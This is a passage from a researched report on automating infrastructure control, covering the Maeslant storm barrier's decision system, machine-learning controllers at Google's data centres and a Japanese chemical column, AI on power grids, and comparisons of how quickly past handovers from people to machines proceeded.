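Each unnecessary closure would have cost the port millions of guilders, and a barrier that stays shut traps the water of the Rhine behind it. The developers therefore allowed the computer to fail to close the barrier when necessary no more than once in 10,000 times, and to fail to open it no more than once in 100,000. The limit on failing to open was stricter because river water rising behind the gates could destroy the whole barrier.

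The system is called BOS, from the Dutch for "decision and support system". Building it took three years and about 25 person-years of work, and produced 450,000 lines of code. The developers wrote much of the specification in mathematical notation and used a program to search their models for states in which processes would wait for each other indefinitely. This exposed serious errors in early designs, though the team did not completely prove any line of the finished code correct. BOS became fully operational in October 1998, more than a year after the barrier opened.

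### What the computer measures, and what it does first

BOS uses weather forecasts and readings from weather stations and water gauges to simulate the coming flood. Every ten minutes it recalculates the expected water levels at Rotterdam and at Dordrecht, further inland. It calls out the operating team if the forecast for Rotterdam reaches 2.60 metres above the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. It closes the barrier if the forecast exceeds 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or 2.90 at Dordrecht. BOS has to act on a forecast because the gates take well over an hour to close and ships need time to clear the channel.

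BOS sends commands to local controllers, which work the pumps and motors and report when they have started and finished each step. According to Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, BOS first sends a message to the harbour control centre, then has the docks filled until the gates float, and only then opens the dock doors. The gates swing out to the middle of the channel, take in water and sink to the bed.

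If the harbour does not confirm the message within a time limit, BOS issues a warning and carries on. This arrangement differs from an advisory system because the barrier can close without the harbour's reply. While modelling these rules, Goorden and colleagues at first assumed that the docks could not start filling until the harbour had confirmed the message, but experts on the system corrected them.

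At the Eastern Scheldt barrier, completed eleven years earlier in the south-west of the country, a team closes the gates instead, and an automatic system stands by in case the team fails to.

### From one in 1,000 to one in ten

Soon after the barrier opened, experts at Rijkswaterstaat began to doubt that it met its requirement. A new analysis in 2003 estimated that it would fail to close about once in ten requests, a hundred times more often than the design allowed.

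The barrier had not deteriorated. Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the difference. The designers had assumed a maintenance organisation of a very high standard, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up. They had also estimated one failure probability for all of the software together, while the new analysts estimated one for each software task. To see how much this matters, suppose that a closure depends on 50 tasks and that each fails once in 1,000 times. The chance that at least one fails is

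$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

or about one in 20. In the new analysis, even the most reliable single task had a higher failure probability than the designers had allowed for all the software.

Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not achieve a failure rate of one in 1,000 closures. A 2006 study found that a limit of one in 100 would mean raising only 6 to 12 km of dikes, and the authority adopted that limit. To meet even this, it brought people back, giving staff a formal role in repairing or working around equipment and software failures during a closure. It also reorganised maintenance around the parts whose failure mattered most. As a rough illustration, if the machinery fails once in ten closures and the team resolves nine in ten of those failures, the barrier fails once in 100 closures.

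In the original argument for automation, people were mainly a source of error. The revised calculation also includes their ability to correct the machine's errors. A person may be less reliable than a computer at starting a long procedure on time, but far better at finding a valve that has jammed unexpectedly.

The authority has struggled to keep to one in 100 as well, and has since added a second way of controlling the system that fills and empties the gates. The analysis behind the figure runs to more than 1,200 pages of diagrams, which Mooyaart considers difficult or even impossible to update. Rijkswaterstaat's reliability experts have said that it misses important kinds of failure, a concern that Waasdorp (2025) took up in another Delft thesis. Mooyaart calculates that the barrier's failure to close accounts for more than 70% of Rotterdam's flood frequency, far more than storms too high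 for the closed barrier or a collapse of its structure.

### December 2023

The barrier's threshold is so high that the sea did not reach it for 26 years. *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Maeslant Barrier* (Van den Brink and de Goederen, 2017) counts one storm closure between 1997 and 2016, in November 2007. Another followed in January 2018, after Rijkswaterstaat had lowered the threshold to 2.6 metres, as Dutch Water Sector reported. The computer started that closure itself, but only because of the lower threshold. *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* (Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman) classes all closures before December 2023 as tests or interventions by the barrier's managers.

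Storm Pia brought the first automatic closure at the normal threshold. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, Rijkswaterstaat's report on the storm, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December, about 01:00 | BOS pages the operating team and expects to close at 20:10 |
| 03:00 | The team is complete on both banks and at the smaller Hartel barrier |
| 12:10 | The port receives an advance warning |
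| 16:30 | The port receives the request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | The signals for ships turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates float out |
| 20:40 | The gates begin to sink |
| 21:30 | Both gates rest on the bed |
| 22 December, about 02:00 | The river stands higher than the sea |
| 04:00 | The gates are afloat again |
| 04:30 | The gates are back in their docks |
| 05:00 | Shipping resumes |

The sea peaked at 3.13 metres at the mouth of the channel, while the level at Rotterdam rose no higher than 2.44 metres. The decision to close the barrier was real, and it was marginal, because Rijkswaterstaat's forecasters had expected exactly 3.00 metres at Rotterdam with the barrier open. BOS controlled the entire closure. The team watched, ready to step in if the computer failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but never had to. This is supervisory control, and the team had 19 hours to use its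 veto.

The date of this handover depends on what counts as regular service. BOS had been ready to close the barrier since October 1998, but first triggered a closure under its normal rule 25 years later. As with the Victoria line, there is no halfway date.

One success is weak evidence of the barrier's failure rate, as it was for Garmin's Autoland. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100 would take about 300 closures in a row without a failure, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Rijkswaterstaat test-closes the barrier once a year, before the storm season, and tests don't reproduce the waves and wind of a storm. The engineers therefore have to estimate the failure rate by analysis.

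Rare use also makes the fallback hard to maintain. Rijkswaterstaat has trouble attracting young technicians and keeping them long enough to pass knowledge on, according to Bakker and colleagues. They have built a digital replica of the barrier on which staff can replay past closures. A Rijkswaterstaat contract notice, *Aankondiging van een wijziging meerjarig onderhoud van de stormvloedkeringen Maeslantkering en Hartelkering*, provides for two team members at the barrier during the storm seasons from October 2023 to April 2025.

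The software has the same problem. Goorden and colleagues report that too few people at Rijkswaterstaat's industrial partners can still fully understand the mathematical specifications written in the 1990s. The part of BOS that holds the rules for closing was specified only in ordinary text, which lists the steps but doesn't always give the reasons for their order. BOS still works as its designers intended, but Goorden and colleagues doubt that an existing software company could reuse the mathematical specifications to renovate or replace it.

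## Machine-learning controllers since 2016: cooling plant, chemical works and the grid

Engineers wrote the rules that the Maeslant barrier's computer follows. Since 2016 some companies have given control decisions to machine-learning systems, which derive their own rules from data or simulated practice. Google had such a system controlling the cooling at several data centres by 2018, and a Japanese chemical company adopted one for a distillation column in 2023. Electricity companies use machine learning to forecast and advise, but have been much more cautious about letting it control the grid.

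### Rules that nobody wrote

The reservoir rule $q_{in} = q_0 + K(h^* - h)$ has one number that sets the strength of the response, $K$. An engineer can work out from it how the valve will respond at any depth, including depths that have never occurred. For a learned controller, the engineer writes a score instead, such as

$$r = -(h^* - h)^2 - cE$$

where $E$ is the electricity the pumps use in one step and $c$ sets how much the bill matters compared with the water level. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, often on a simulator, and adjusts itself to raise its total score over many steps. The result is a policy, a function that takes the current readings and returns an action. It can balance conflicting aims and use dozens of readings at once, which is hard to do with handwritten rules. But it may contain thousands of fitted numbers, none with a plain meaning like that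 of $K$.

Other learned controllers fit a model of the equipment to past data and search it for the best action. Either kind can go wrong in conditions that its data or simulator didn't cover. For example, a cooling fan's power consumption rises with the cube of its speed. If engineers have data only from 40% to 60% of full speed and draw a straight line through the two ends, the line predicts 14% of full power at half speed, close to the true 12.5%. At full speed it predicts 52%, about half the true figure. A more flexible model would fit better between 40% and 60%, but the data still couldn't correct it at full speed. Searching for the best action makes this worse, because a program that minimizes predicted energy use will tend to pick actions whose energy use the model underestimates.

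Engineers can't solve the problem by testing either. Twenty sensors with ten possible readings each have $10^{20}$ combinations, and checking a million of them a second would take about three million years. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is easier to check, even though a computer also worked out its rules, because engineers can examine the finished table of rules before any aircraft carries it.

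### Limits around the learned part

Engineers can instead put conventional equipment around the learned controller. The simplest kind is a hard limit on its output:

$$q = \min(q_{max}, \max(q_{min}, q_{learned}))$$

If a valve's limits are 0 and 150 litres a second and the controller outputs a setting of 400, the valve delivers 150. The limit holds however the controller arrived at that setting, so engineers can verify it without understanding the control policy.

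A sequence of permitted actions can still do harm. An inflow of zero is harmless for ten minutes, but the reservoir will drain if it continues all night. A second safeguard therefore has to monitor the water level and switch to the old fixed rule if the level leaves a safe range. It should have its own gauge, since a fault in a shared one could give both the controller and the safeguard false readings.

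These safeguards also need a safe fallback. A chemical works can usually shut down, and a data centre can return to its old cooling rules. A power grid cannot safely be shut down, so a learned grid controller would need another controller ready to take over immediately.

### Google's data centres

Servers overheat without constant cooling, and the pumps, fans and chillers use a lot of electricity. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, the London AI company Google had bought two years earlier, introduced a program that recommended settings for this equipment. DeepMind claimed the program cut the cooling bill by 40%. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

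The operators asked for the change to automatic control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), Google's own account, reports that staff had learned useful practices from the program, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The automatic version works on a five-minute cycle, so a person would have 288 sets of instructions to approve each day.

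Each cycle goes as follows:

1. The program collects readings from thousands of sensors at the data centre.
2. Neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions fitted to data, predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The program discards actions in which it has low confidence, and picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that also satisfies safety limits set by the operators.
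4. It sends the instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits and carries them out.

Discarding low-confidence actions addresses the fan problem directly, provided the program detects when conditions differ from those in its data. The two sets of limits don't depend on that detection. Google listed eight safeguards in all, and operators can switch from AI control back to the fixed rules at any time.

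Gasparik and colleagues reported a 12% improvement in cooling efficiency when automatic control began, and around 30% nine months later. Google deliberately kept the controller within a narrower range than it might have used, giving up some savings for reliability. That may be why the 30% is below the 40% claimed for the advisory system, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Both come from Google. The 30% is based on a comparison with past performance, and Google doesn't explain in its account how it allowed for the weather. Weather could affect the comparison, since one operator praised the program for learning to use winter conditions to produce colder water.

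The same operator said, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." That improvement also makes the controller harder to verify, because the results of a test in January may not hold in June. The fixed limits are easier to rely on because they stay the same until somebody changes them.

How much control Google handed over is less clear than its announcement suggests. Fixed rules already ran much of the cooling equipment, so replacing them with a learned controller swapped one automated system for another, as when utilities replaced analog grid controllers with digital ones. The handover from people to machines covers the adjustments that managers had previously approved. Google also owned the buildings, equipment and software, and its operators could return to the old rules within minutes if they disliked the results.

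### One column at a chemical works

The Japanese case is a clearer handover because operators had been setting the valves by hand. The chemical company JSR had a distillation column that separated two substances with similar boiling points. The operators had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and the product pure, while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could suddenly change the air temperature and disrupt all three.

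Most chemical plants use PID control, which is the reservoir rule plus the term that removes the leftover error and another that responds to how fast the error is changing. More advanced systems use a mathematical model to adjust the targets of the PID loops. According to Yokogawa (2022), the control-equipment maker that worked with JSR, neither method could manage this part of the column, so experienced operators controlled it around the clock.

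Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement-learning program in 2018. In 2019 they tried it on a training rig with three connected water tanks, and then on a simulation of a whole chemical plant. The project with JSR began in August 2020, with a subsidy from the Japanese government. The engineers built a simulator from the column's design data, in which the program learned its policy. They checked the policy against past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong. Then, before connecting the program to the valves, they ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

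The plant kept its existing interlocks, which prevent equipment from starting unless certain conditions hold, and its emergency shutdown system. The companies also planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned. A bad policy could have spoiled a batch or caused a shutdown, but it could have caused an accident only if the interlocks and emergency shutdown system had failed to prevent it.

The program controlled the column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reported that all the product met the required standard and that "basically, no human intervention was required". The AI controlled one distillation column within a conventional system that ran the rest of the plant, although Yokogawa said in its headline that AI had autonomously controlled a chemical plant.

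After a maintenance shutdown, the companies continued the test for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reported stable control through outdoor temperatures varying by about 40°C, and said the same policy still worked after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. The company claimed a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's use.

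The longer test is much better evidence than the first because it covered all the seasons, but neither can show that serious failures are rare. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, 35 days without one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one about every 12 days, and a full year without one with a rate as high as one about every four months. The veteran operators' approval is useful evidence of another kind, since they could recognise a bad instruction before it caused a failure, though they could judge only the situations that came up.

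In March 2023 ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, agreed to adopt the system officially. Yokogawa called this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. Google's managers had made a similar claim in 2018 for large-scale autonomous industrial control, so which came first depends on the definition. A later Yokogawa article about the AI control is titled *"A world's first" is now routine*. JSR's head of production technology said one reason for wanting the system was that the people who kept plants safe were ageing and there were too few to replace them.

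### Electricity: forecasts, advice and action

Electricity companies use "AI" for everything from customer chatbots to control. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the US Department of Energy by researchers at its Idaho National Laboratory, divides the uses into detection, prediction, control and optimisation, and business tasks. Asking whether each tool forecasts, advises or acts helps to identify handovers.

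Forecasting is the most established use. Utilities have long predicted demand from weather and past consumption, and learned models can pick up more complicated patterns. Verdict reports a growing gap, in the hundreds of megawatts, between older models' load forecasts and actual demand as generation and consumption change. Machine learning can also predict which transformers are likely to fail. Forecasts don't control equipment directly, but they can affect the grid without a person's approval if a program automatically uses them to schedule generators.

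The advisory tools mostly help staff deal with large amounts of information. California's grid operator has been piloting an assistant that reads outage reports, matches them to network data and summarises the likely effects. Staff previously sorted these reports by hand, often under time pressure. The Southwest Power Pool, another American grid operator, is working on software to speed up studies of how new power stations would affect its network. The studies take 18 to 27 months, and the operator hopes to cut this by up to 80%. Both tools could change how a grid runs, but neither directly operates equipment such as circuit breakers. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built ChatGrid, which uses generative AI to help people visualise a power grid.

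Learned systems that act on the grid are harder to find. Researchers have studied reinforcement learning for automatic generation control, battery dispatch and network switching. They have also trained neural networks to imitate the slow calculations that find the cheapest safe output for each generator. In some designs, a conventional physics-based program checks the neural network's answer before it is used. Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the industry was still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation of the grid.

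Their main example of closed-loop use is Entergy Louisiana, a utility whose system analyses smart-meter data and has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. The same system also predicts which transformers are about to fail so that crews can replace them, and the description doesn't separate the two functions. It is therefore unclear whether a learned policy chose the new routes or conventional switching did, guided by a learned forecast. The example also concerns local distribution lines, not the balance of a whole grid.

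In a British trial, software reduced a data centre's power consumption in response to simulated emergencies, demand spikes at half-time in football matches and requests for reductions lasting up to ten hours. Enlit World's *AI demonstrates data centre demand management* reported that the software cut the load by 30% in roughly 30 seconds, while New Energy World gave 40 seconds. That could help after the loss of a power station, but the cascade that cut Spain off from France took only 24 seconds. The trial automated a customer's response to the grid and did not change how the network's own equipment was controlled.

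Speed is one obstacle to copying Google's design. A cooling plant changes slowly enough for a program in a distant data centre to send instructions every five minutes. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a battery that must respond within one second, although data takes five seconds to travel to the controller and back. In such cases the learned controller would have to run at the battery or substation, where it would have less computing power and less data about the network.

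### From advice to control

Stewart and colleagues rated both the harm that a compromised or faulty AI could do in each job and the harm of not using AI for it. Autonomous grid control got the highest rating for harm from bad AI, but only a moderate one for harm from not using AI. Fault detection got a high rating for harm from not using AI, because slow detection can prolong outages and leave fallen lines undiscovered. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment and warn that the severity depends on the system. Still, the ratings suggest that utilities have more to gain from using machine learning to detect faults than to control the grid.

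For utilities that do want learned control, they recommend introducing it gradually. The AI first runs in "shadow mode" for some months, making recommendations alongside human decisions without affecting the grid. Next, a person approves each recommendation before it takes effect. Once the AI has met clear criteria, for example that 99% of its recommendations prove correct, it can act alone on specific functions. At Google's rate of 288 decisions a day, a system that just met this standard would make about three mistakes a day. That could be acceptable if the mistakes waste a little energy, but not if one of them disconnects a city, so the criterion also needs to cover how serious the mistakes are.

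The researchers also want manual overrides, backup controllers of a different design, and "watchdog" programs that check the AI's inputs and processing time. A manual override works only if somebody still knows how to run the grid without the AI, and the researchers list the loss of those skills as a risk.

| Case | Invention | First regular service | Half converted | Completion | Fallback removed |
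|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | 2016, as advice | By August 2018 | No published date | No published date | No, operators could return to fixed rules |
| ENEOS Materials' column | 2018 algorithm, 2019 rig test | March 2023 | Same day, for this column | Same day, for this column | No, the plant kept its older safety systems |
| Learned control of a whole grid | Research studies | No example in Stewart and colleagues' 2025 survey | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

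The chemical case took about five years from algorithm to regular service, but only one column switched. The share of all hand-operated columns that have switched would be a more useful measure, but nobody has published it.

### RAND's cold week

RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled what AI might do for a grid if many companies used it. In the first study, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *The use of AI for improving energy security*, used an open-source computer model of the European electricity system to compare scenarios with and without particular AI applications. RAND later summarised the results for one bitterly cold week:

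- Automatic heating and cooling controls in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%.
- Shifting consumption to cheaper hours, for example by running washing machines in the evening, improved reserves and smoothed demand but had little effect on prices.
- Automatic control of wind turbines produced almost no savings.

The first two applications work on the customer's side of the electricity meter. A building's controls can reduce its demand without having authority over the grid, so this is a comparatively safe place to start. But Van Soest and colleagues assumed the effect of each application in their model. They estimated how much a given cut in demand would help in a very cold week, and didn't test whether AI would achieve it. A conventional thermostat that saved the same energy would produce the same gain. They also caution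 that their approach may have missed benefits on the grid's side of the meter, and that combining applications didn't necessarily improve every measure of energy security.

### When many operators use AI

The second study found a possible problem with widespread use. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, adapted an existing game about an electrical grid. Some players generate power and others, called load aggregators, buy it for groups of consumers. A generator that produces $P_i$ receives

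$$u_i = -(\alpha_i P_i^2 + \beta_i P_i) - \lambda M$$

where the first part is its production cost, $M$ is the mismatch between supply and demand across the grid, and $\lambda$ makes that mismatch expensive. Aggregators gain from consumption but pay the same penalty.

At each step the program picks one player at random to reconsider its output or load. The player chooses option $a$ with probability

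$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

Players are more likely to choose better options, and a higher $T$ brings the best one closer to certain, but they can still choose badly. Players with AI can choose any option, while those without it can choose only options close to what they are already doing. The researchers tried 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI players of each kind, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

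With one AI player of each kind, the grid improved slowly towards the best overall result. With three, it got there faster and stayed fairly stable. With six or more, it improved faster still, but more and more runs then dropped to a much worse result and stayed there.

RAND's summary for general readers says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The working paper gives a different reason, which follows from the formula. An AI player occasionally chooses badly, and because it can choose from the full range, it may change output by a huge amount. The next player may be unable to compensate, or may make another mistake. A player limited to nearby options can make only small mistakes, which others can easily correct.

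A longer list of options also makes mistakes more frequent. If the best option has $Tu = 0$ and every alternative has $Tu = -7$, the chance of choosing badly is about 0.4% with four alternatives and about 8% with a hundred, although each bad option is no more attractive than before.

This makes the result much less surprising, and less specific to AI. In the original game every player had the full range of options, and when Tapia and colleagues reproduced it, many runs ended in the same poor result. They changed the game by restricting the options of players without AI, and those players steadied the grid. They also tested AI that made decisions more often, lost communications less often or was more likely to pick the best option, and none of these changes made performance collapse. The game leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, and the researchers couldn't fully replicate the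 original's published results. The game is therefore weak evidence about what share of AI operators a real grid could tolerate.

The study is better evidence for limiting how far a controller can move at once. When the researchers restricted the AI players to nearby options as well, the collapse no longer occurred and the grid settled quickly. The final result was worse than with a few unrestricted AI players, but several times better than after a collapse. Google made a similar trade-off when it confined its cooling controller to a narrow range. Tapia and colleagues think a somewhat wider but still limited range might recover some of the lost performance.

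## What made handovers fast or slow

The table below gives the five dates for the main cases, with a dash where a date is unknown.

| Decision | Invention | First regular service | Half converted | Completion | Fallback removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting calls, Bell System | 1889 | 1919 | 1930s | 1978 | By 1978, exchange by exchange |
| Balancing US grid areas | – | By about 1940 | – | – | – |
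| Landing an airliner | – | 1965 | Not reached | Not reached | No |
| Avoiding collisions (TCAS), US airliners | By 1982 | 1990 | 1990–1993 | 1993 | No |
| Separating US air traffic | – | None, plan cancelled in 1994 | Not reached | Not reached | No |
| Braking at signals, US railroads | By 1914 | 1914 | By 2018 | 2020 | No |
| Driving metros with no staff on board, worldwide | By 1981 | 1981 | Not reached | Not reached | – |
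| Driving Rio Tinto's ore trains | – | 2018 | After 2018 | – | – |
| Dosing and pumping, US waterworks | – | – | – | – | – |
| Closing the Maeslant barrier | – | 1998 | None | 1998 | No |
| Adjusting Google's cooling | 2016, as advice | By 2018 | – | – | No |
| Setting valves on ENEOS Materials' column | 2018 | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 | No |

TCAS is only an advisory system on most aircraft, but it belongs in the comparison because airlines had to install it throughout their fleets by a fixed date. The halfway and completion dates for railroads are based only on the lines that the 2008 law covered.

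AT&T took 30 years to get from invention to first regular service, TCAS took at least eight, and the chemical column took about five. Getting from first service to completion took AT&T 59 years and the railroads 106, but it took airlines only about three and a half years with TCAS.

Leaving out unfinished cases makes handovers look much faster. Five rows describe a spread across many sites and give the time from first service to half converted, or at least a minimum for it. That time was under four years for TCAS, 11 to 21 for telephones and about a century for train braking. It is already more than 45 years for metros and more than 61 for landings. The median of the five is therefore more than 45 years. Without the two unfinished cases, metros and landings, it would be 11 to 21 years.

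Only the telephone row has a date for the removal of the fallback.

### Before and after the decision

A handover can be slow because the decision takes a long time or because the work that follows does. Three completed conversions have a decision that can be dated.

| Case | Start of the count | Decision to convert | Completion | Years before | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US train braking | 1970, first NTSB recommendation | 2008, law | 2020 | 38 | 12 |
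| TCAS, US airliners | 1956, Grand Canyon collision | 1987, law | 1993 | 31 | 6 |
| Bell telephones | 1889, Strowger's switch | 1917, advice to regional companies | 1978 | 28 | 61 |

In two of the three cases, the decision took longer than the installation, but choosing a different starting date can reverse that. According to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), the Federal Railroad Administration directed Amtrak in 1998 to install a new control system on parts of the line between Washington and Boston. If the count starts then, the country took 10 years to decide and 12 to install. For TCAS, the two periods are six years each if the count starts in 1981, when the FAA chose the design.

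The choice of end point matters as much. AT&T converted all its exchanges, whereas the 2008 law covered about two-fifths of the American rail system. If AT&T had needed to convert only two-fifths of its telephones, it would have finished in the 1930s, at most 23 years after its decision, and installing would not have taken longer than deciding. So these cases don't support a general rule that deciding takes longer than installing.

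The waits also had different causes. For much of AT&T's 28 years, the equipment wasn't good enough. The 38 years for train braking included several refusals by the Federal Railroad Administration. The Congressional Research Service records that in 1984 the agency saw no compelling reason to change the 80-mile-an-hour threshold set in 1947. In 1998 it turned down a recommendation to require automatic separation wherever passenger trains ran, replying that the technology was expensive and that passenger operators could gain little unless freight companies invested too. It also feared that the cost would lead to service cuts and push passengers onto less safe forms of transport. When it refused again in 2004, it predicted that the system would become more affordable.

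The railroads' development work continued after the decision. Nearly five years after the 2008 law, GAO found that railroads were still developing more than 20 major components. At the end of 2012, they had fully equipped less than 1% of the locomotives that needed upgrades. Railroads therefore spent much of the 12 years after the decision on the kind of engineering that AT&T had done before its own decision. In air traffic control, the FAA signed its contract before the difficult software existed, and six years later no handover had taken place.

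### Speed, and dependence on other work

Machines took over earliest where people could not have run the system for even a day without them, as with governors and relays on power grids. But tasks that are too fast for people only in rare emergencies can stay manual for decades, as connecting shunt reactors did in Spain. Similarly, most American train drivers braked without automatic protection for a century after machines could have provided it.

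There is better evidence that handovers take longer when the task being automated is tied to other tasks. Feigenbaum and Gross compare AT&T with examples from outside infrastructure. Hybrid seed corn needed no great change in farming, and farmers adopted it quickly where it suited local conditions. But when the US tax agency began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it also had to create a new system of taxpayer identification and move work from branches to central offices. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest looking for bottlenecks to find the tasks that will be hard to automate. This makes sense because work piles up at a task that many others depend on, but it also means the task most worth automating may be the hardest to change.

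The infrastructure cases are mostly consistent, with two exceptions. AT&T had a repeatable routine for conversions by the 1920s but still needed another half-century to finish them. The early train stops required little change to railway work, yet by 1947 they protected only about 6% of passenger track.

### New systems and old ones

A new metro line can be driverless from its first day, and the Maeslant storm surge barrier never had a period of manual control. However, if driverless trains run mainly on new lines, their worldwide share rises only as fast as cities build those lines.

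Converting existing infrastructure can be fast. Google replaced the rules for its cooling plant without rebuilding the plant, and airlines fitted TCAS to aircraft already in service. Installing new equipment doesn't guarantee that people will use it, as automatic landing shows.

### Owners and money

Automatic train braking required nearly 100 railroads, associations, suppliers and service providers to coordinate (METRO Magazine, *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads*, 2020). Commuter railroads generally had to wait for the freight companies or Amtrak to equip the lines commuter trains used.

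Having many owners seems to slow a handover mainly when one owner's machine is of little use without another's. Independent American power companies automated their shared grid one area at a time, while AT&T took 59 years to complete its handover even though it had one parent company.

The railroads may also have been reluctant because they faced a bill that the regulator put at about $14 billion, while most of the safety benefit went to passengers and people living near the tracks. The line at Chatsworth had no automatic train stop before the crash. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reported reason was the cost of equipping freight locomotives as well. Rio Tinto and Google, by contrast, paid for their own systems and kept the savings.

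AT&T also expected to gain, and it delayed longest in small towns, where the gain was smallest. Solo cruising is a partial exception, because the companies that would gain from it are still waiting for regulators.

### Labour opposition

Unions probably delayed the removal of flight engineers and made old metro lines harder to automate. They did much less to stop dial telephones. Feigenbaum and Gross report that AT&T faced government inquiries, newspaper reports of job losses, and congressional hearings at which operators' unions opposed its executives. The company still nearly doubled the share of telephones on dial during the 1930s, and cities with unionised operators were somewhat more likely to convert to dial.

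In the opinion piece *Why AI Changes the Utility Workforce Slowly, and Then Quickly*, Leifman proposes a pattern for regulated industries in which machines first change what a job involves, then the staffing rules become harder to defend, and finally the jobs disappear quickly. Flight engineers fit this pattern well, but they are the only completed example he gives. His other transport examples are copilots, ships' crews and the two-person freight train crews that American regulators required in 2024, and all of them are still disputed. London's Victoria line still has operators 58 years after automating the driving. The pattern is hard to test if cases like these are counted as jobs that have not disappeared yet.

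### Accidents and mandates

Some accidents were soon followed by mandates for automation, but many were not. Congress required TCAS 16 months after the Cerritos collision and automatic train braking 34 days after Chatsworth. Yet only one of the 154 preventable accidents on the NTSB's list led directly to the train-braking law. Collisions that killed 11 people at Silver Spring, Maryland, in 1996 and four at Anding, Mississippi, in 2005 did not produce a mandate.

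In both successful cases, a proposal was ready before the accident. The FAA had already chosen and flown a TCAS design, and the House had already passed a bill on train braking. Accidents may therefore speed up a handover mainly when a proposal is ready. But Cerritos and Chatsworth were also very deadly and happened in or near Los Angeles, where they would get plenty of attention, and this could be the reason instead. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. Accidents can also delay automation, as when regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

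Mandates led to full adoption on the lines and aircraft they covered, though the final deadline for TCAS came two years after the original one and the deadline for railroads came five years after. TCAS took about half as long, probably because it was closer to ready. Officials at the railroads and their regulator told GAO in 2013 that rushing to meet the deadline without enough testing could make train control less reliable. Mandates don't always have a lasting effect, since the train stops ordered in the 1920s largely fell out of use after the Second World War. AT&T automated every exchange without a mandate.

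### Proving safety

Handovers seem to go faster when safety is easy to prove. Engineers can check a relay or a fixed limit on a valve completely, and they adopted both with little dispute. Regulators have not accepted that one tired pilot can safely fly alone for hours, which is much harder to prove.

The difficulty of proof doesn't always determine how fast a handover goes. It didn't delay the handover of the Maeslant barrier, because the Dutch state relied on an estimate that later turned out to be far too optimistic. Regulators approved automatic landing decades ago, but pilots still seldom need it. The effect of proof depends on who demands it, how strict the standard is, and whether anybody wants to use the machine once it has passed.

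### Causes that come together

Six completed cases show how often the proposed causes occur together.

| Case | One owner | New system | Owner keeps most of the gain | Mandate | First service to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maeslant barrier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Same day |
| ENEOS Materials' column | Yes | No | Yes | No | Same day |
| Paris metro line 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | About 1 year |
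| Bell telephones | Yes | No | Yes | No | 59 years |
| TCAS, US airliners | No | No | Partly | Yes | About 3.5 years |
| US train braking | No | No | No | Yes | 106 years |

In every case with a single owner, that owner also kept most of the gain, so we can't tell from the table which of the two affected the speed of the handover. Both mandates applied to industries with many owners. Governments may use mandates where companies won't act on their own. If so, comparing handovers with and without mandates would make mandates look slower than they are.

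Differences in size also make the cases hard to compare. The Bell System matches the chemical column and the Paris line on the nine yes-or-no causes, yet its handover took 59 years. It had thousands of exchanges to convert, while the others were a single column and a single line. Nine such causes can combine in 512 ways, and the record contains about a dozen cases, so no statistical method could separate their effects.

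Comparisons between cases that are alike in most other ways are more useful. TCAS and the FAA's ground system came from the same agency in the same years but differed greatly in how much other work had to change. Singapore, where strikes are very rare, made its new metro lines driverless but kept staff in the cabs of its old ones. These pairs are the best evidence that handovers go faster when little other work has to change and when the infrastructure is built new.

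### Technology in general

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined the spread of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies spread faster.

Arrival dates are often missing from the records, so Comin and Hobijn inferred them from the shape of each country's usage curve. Leaving out the terms for national income, their equation is

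$$m = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - T)$$

where $m$ is the logarithm of usage, $t$ is the year and $T$ is the year the technology arrived. The last term adds $\beta_3/(t-T)$ to the growth rate. If $\beta_3$ is 1, that is 10% a year ten years after arrival and 2% a year after fifty. A curve that is still flattening quickly therefore implies a recent arrival. They estimated $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ from American data, applied them to every other country, and subtracted the invention date from $T$ to get the adoption lag.

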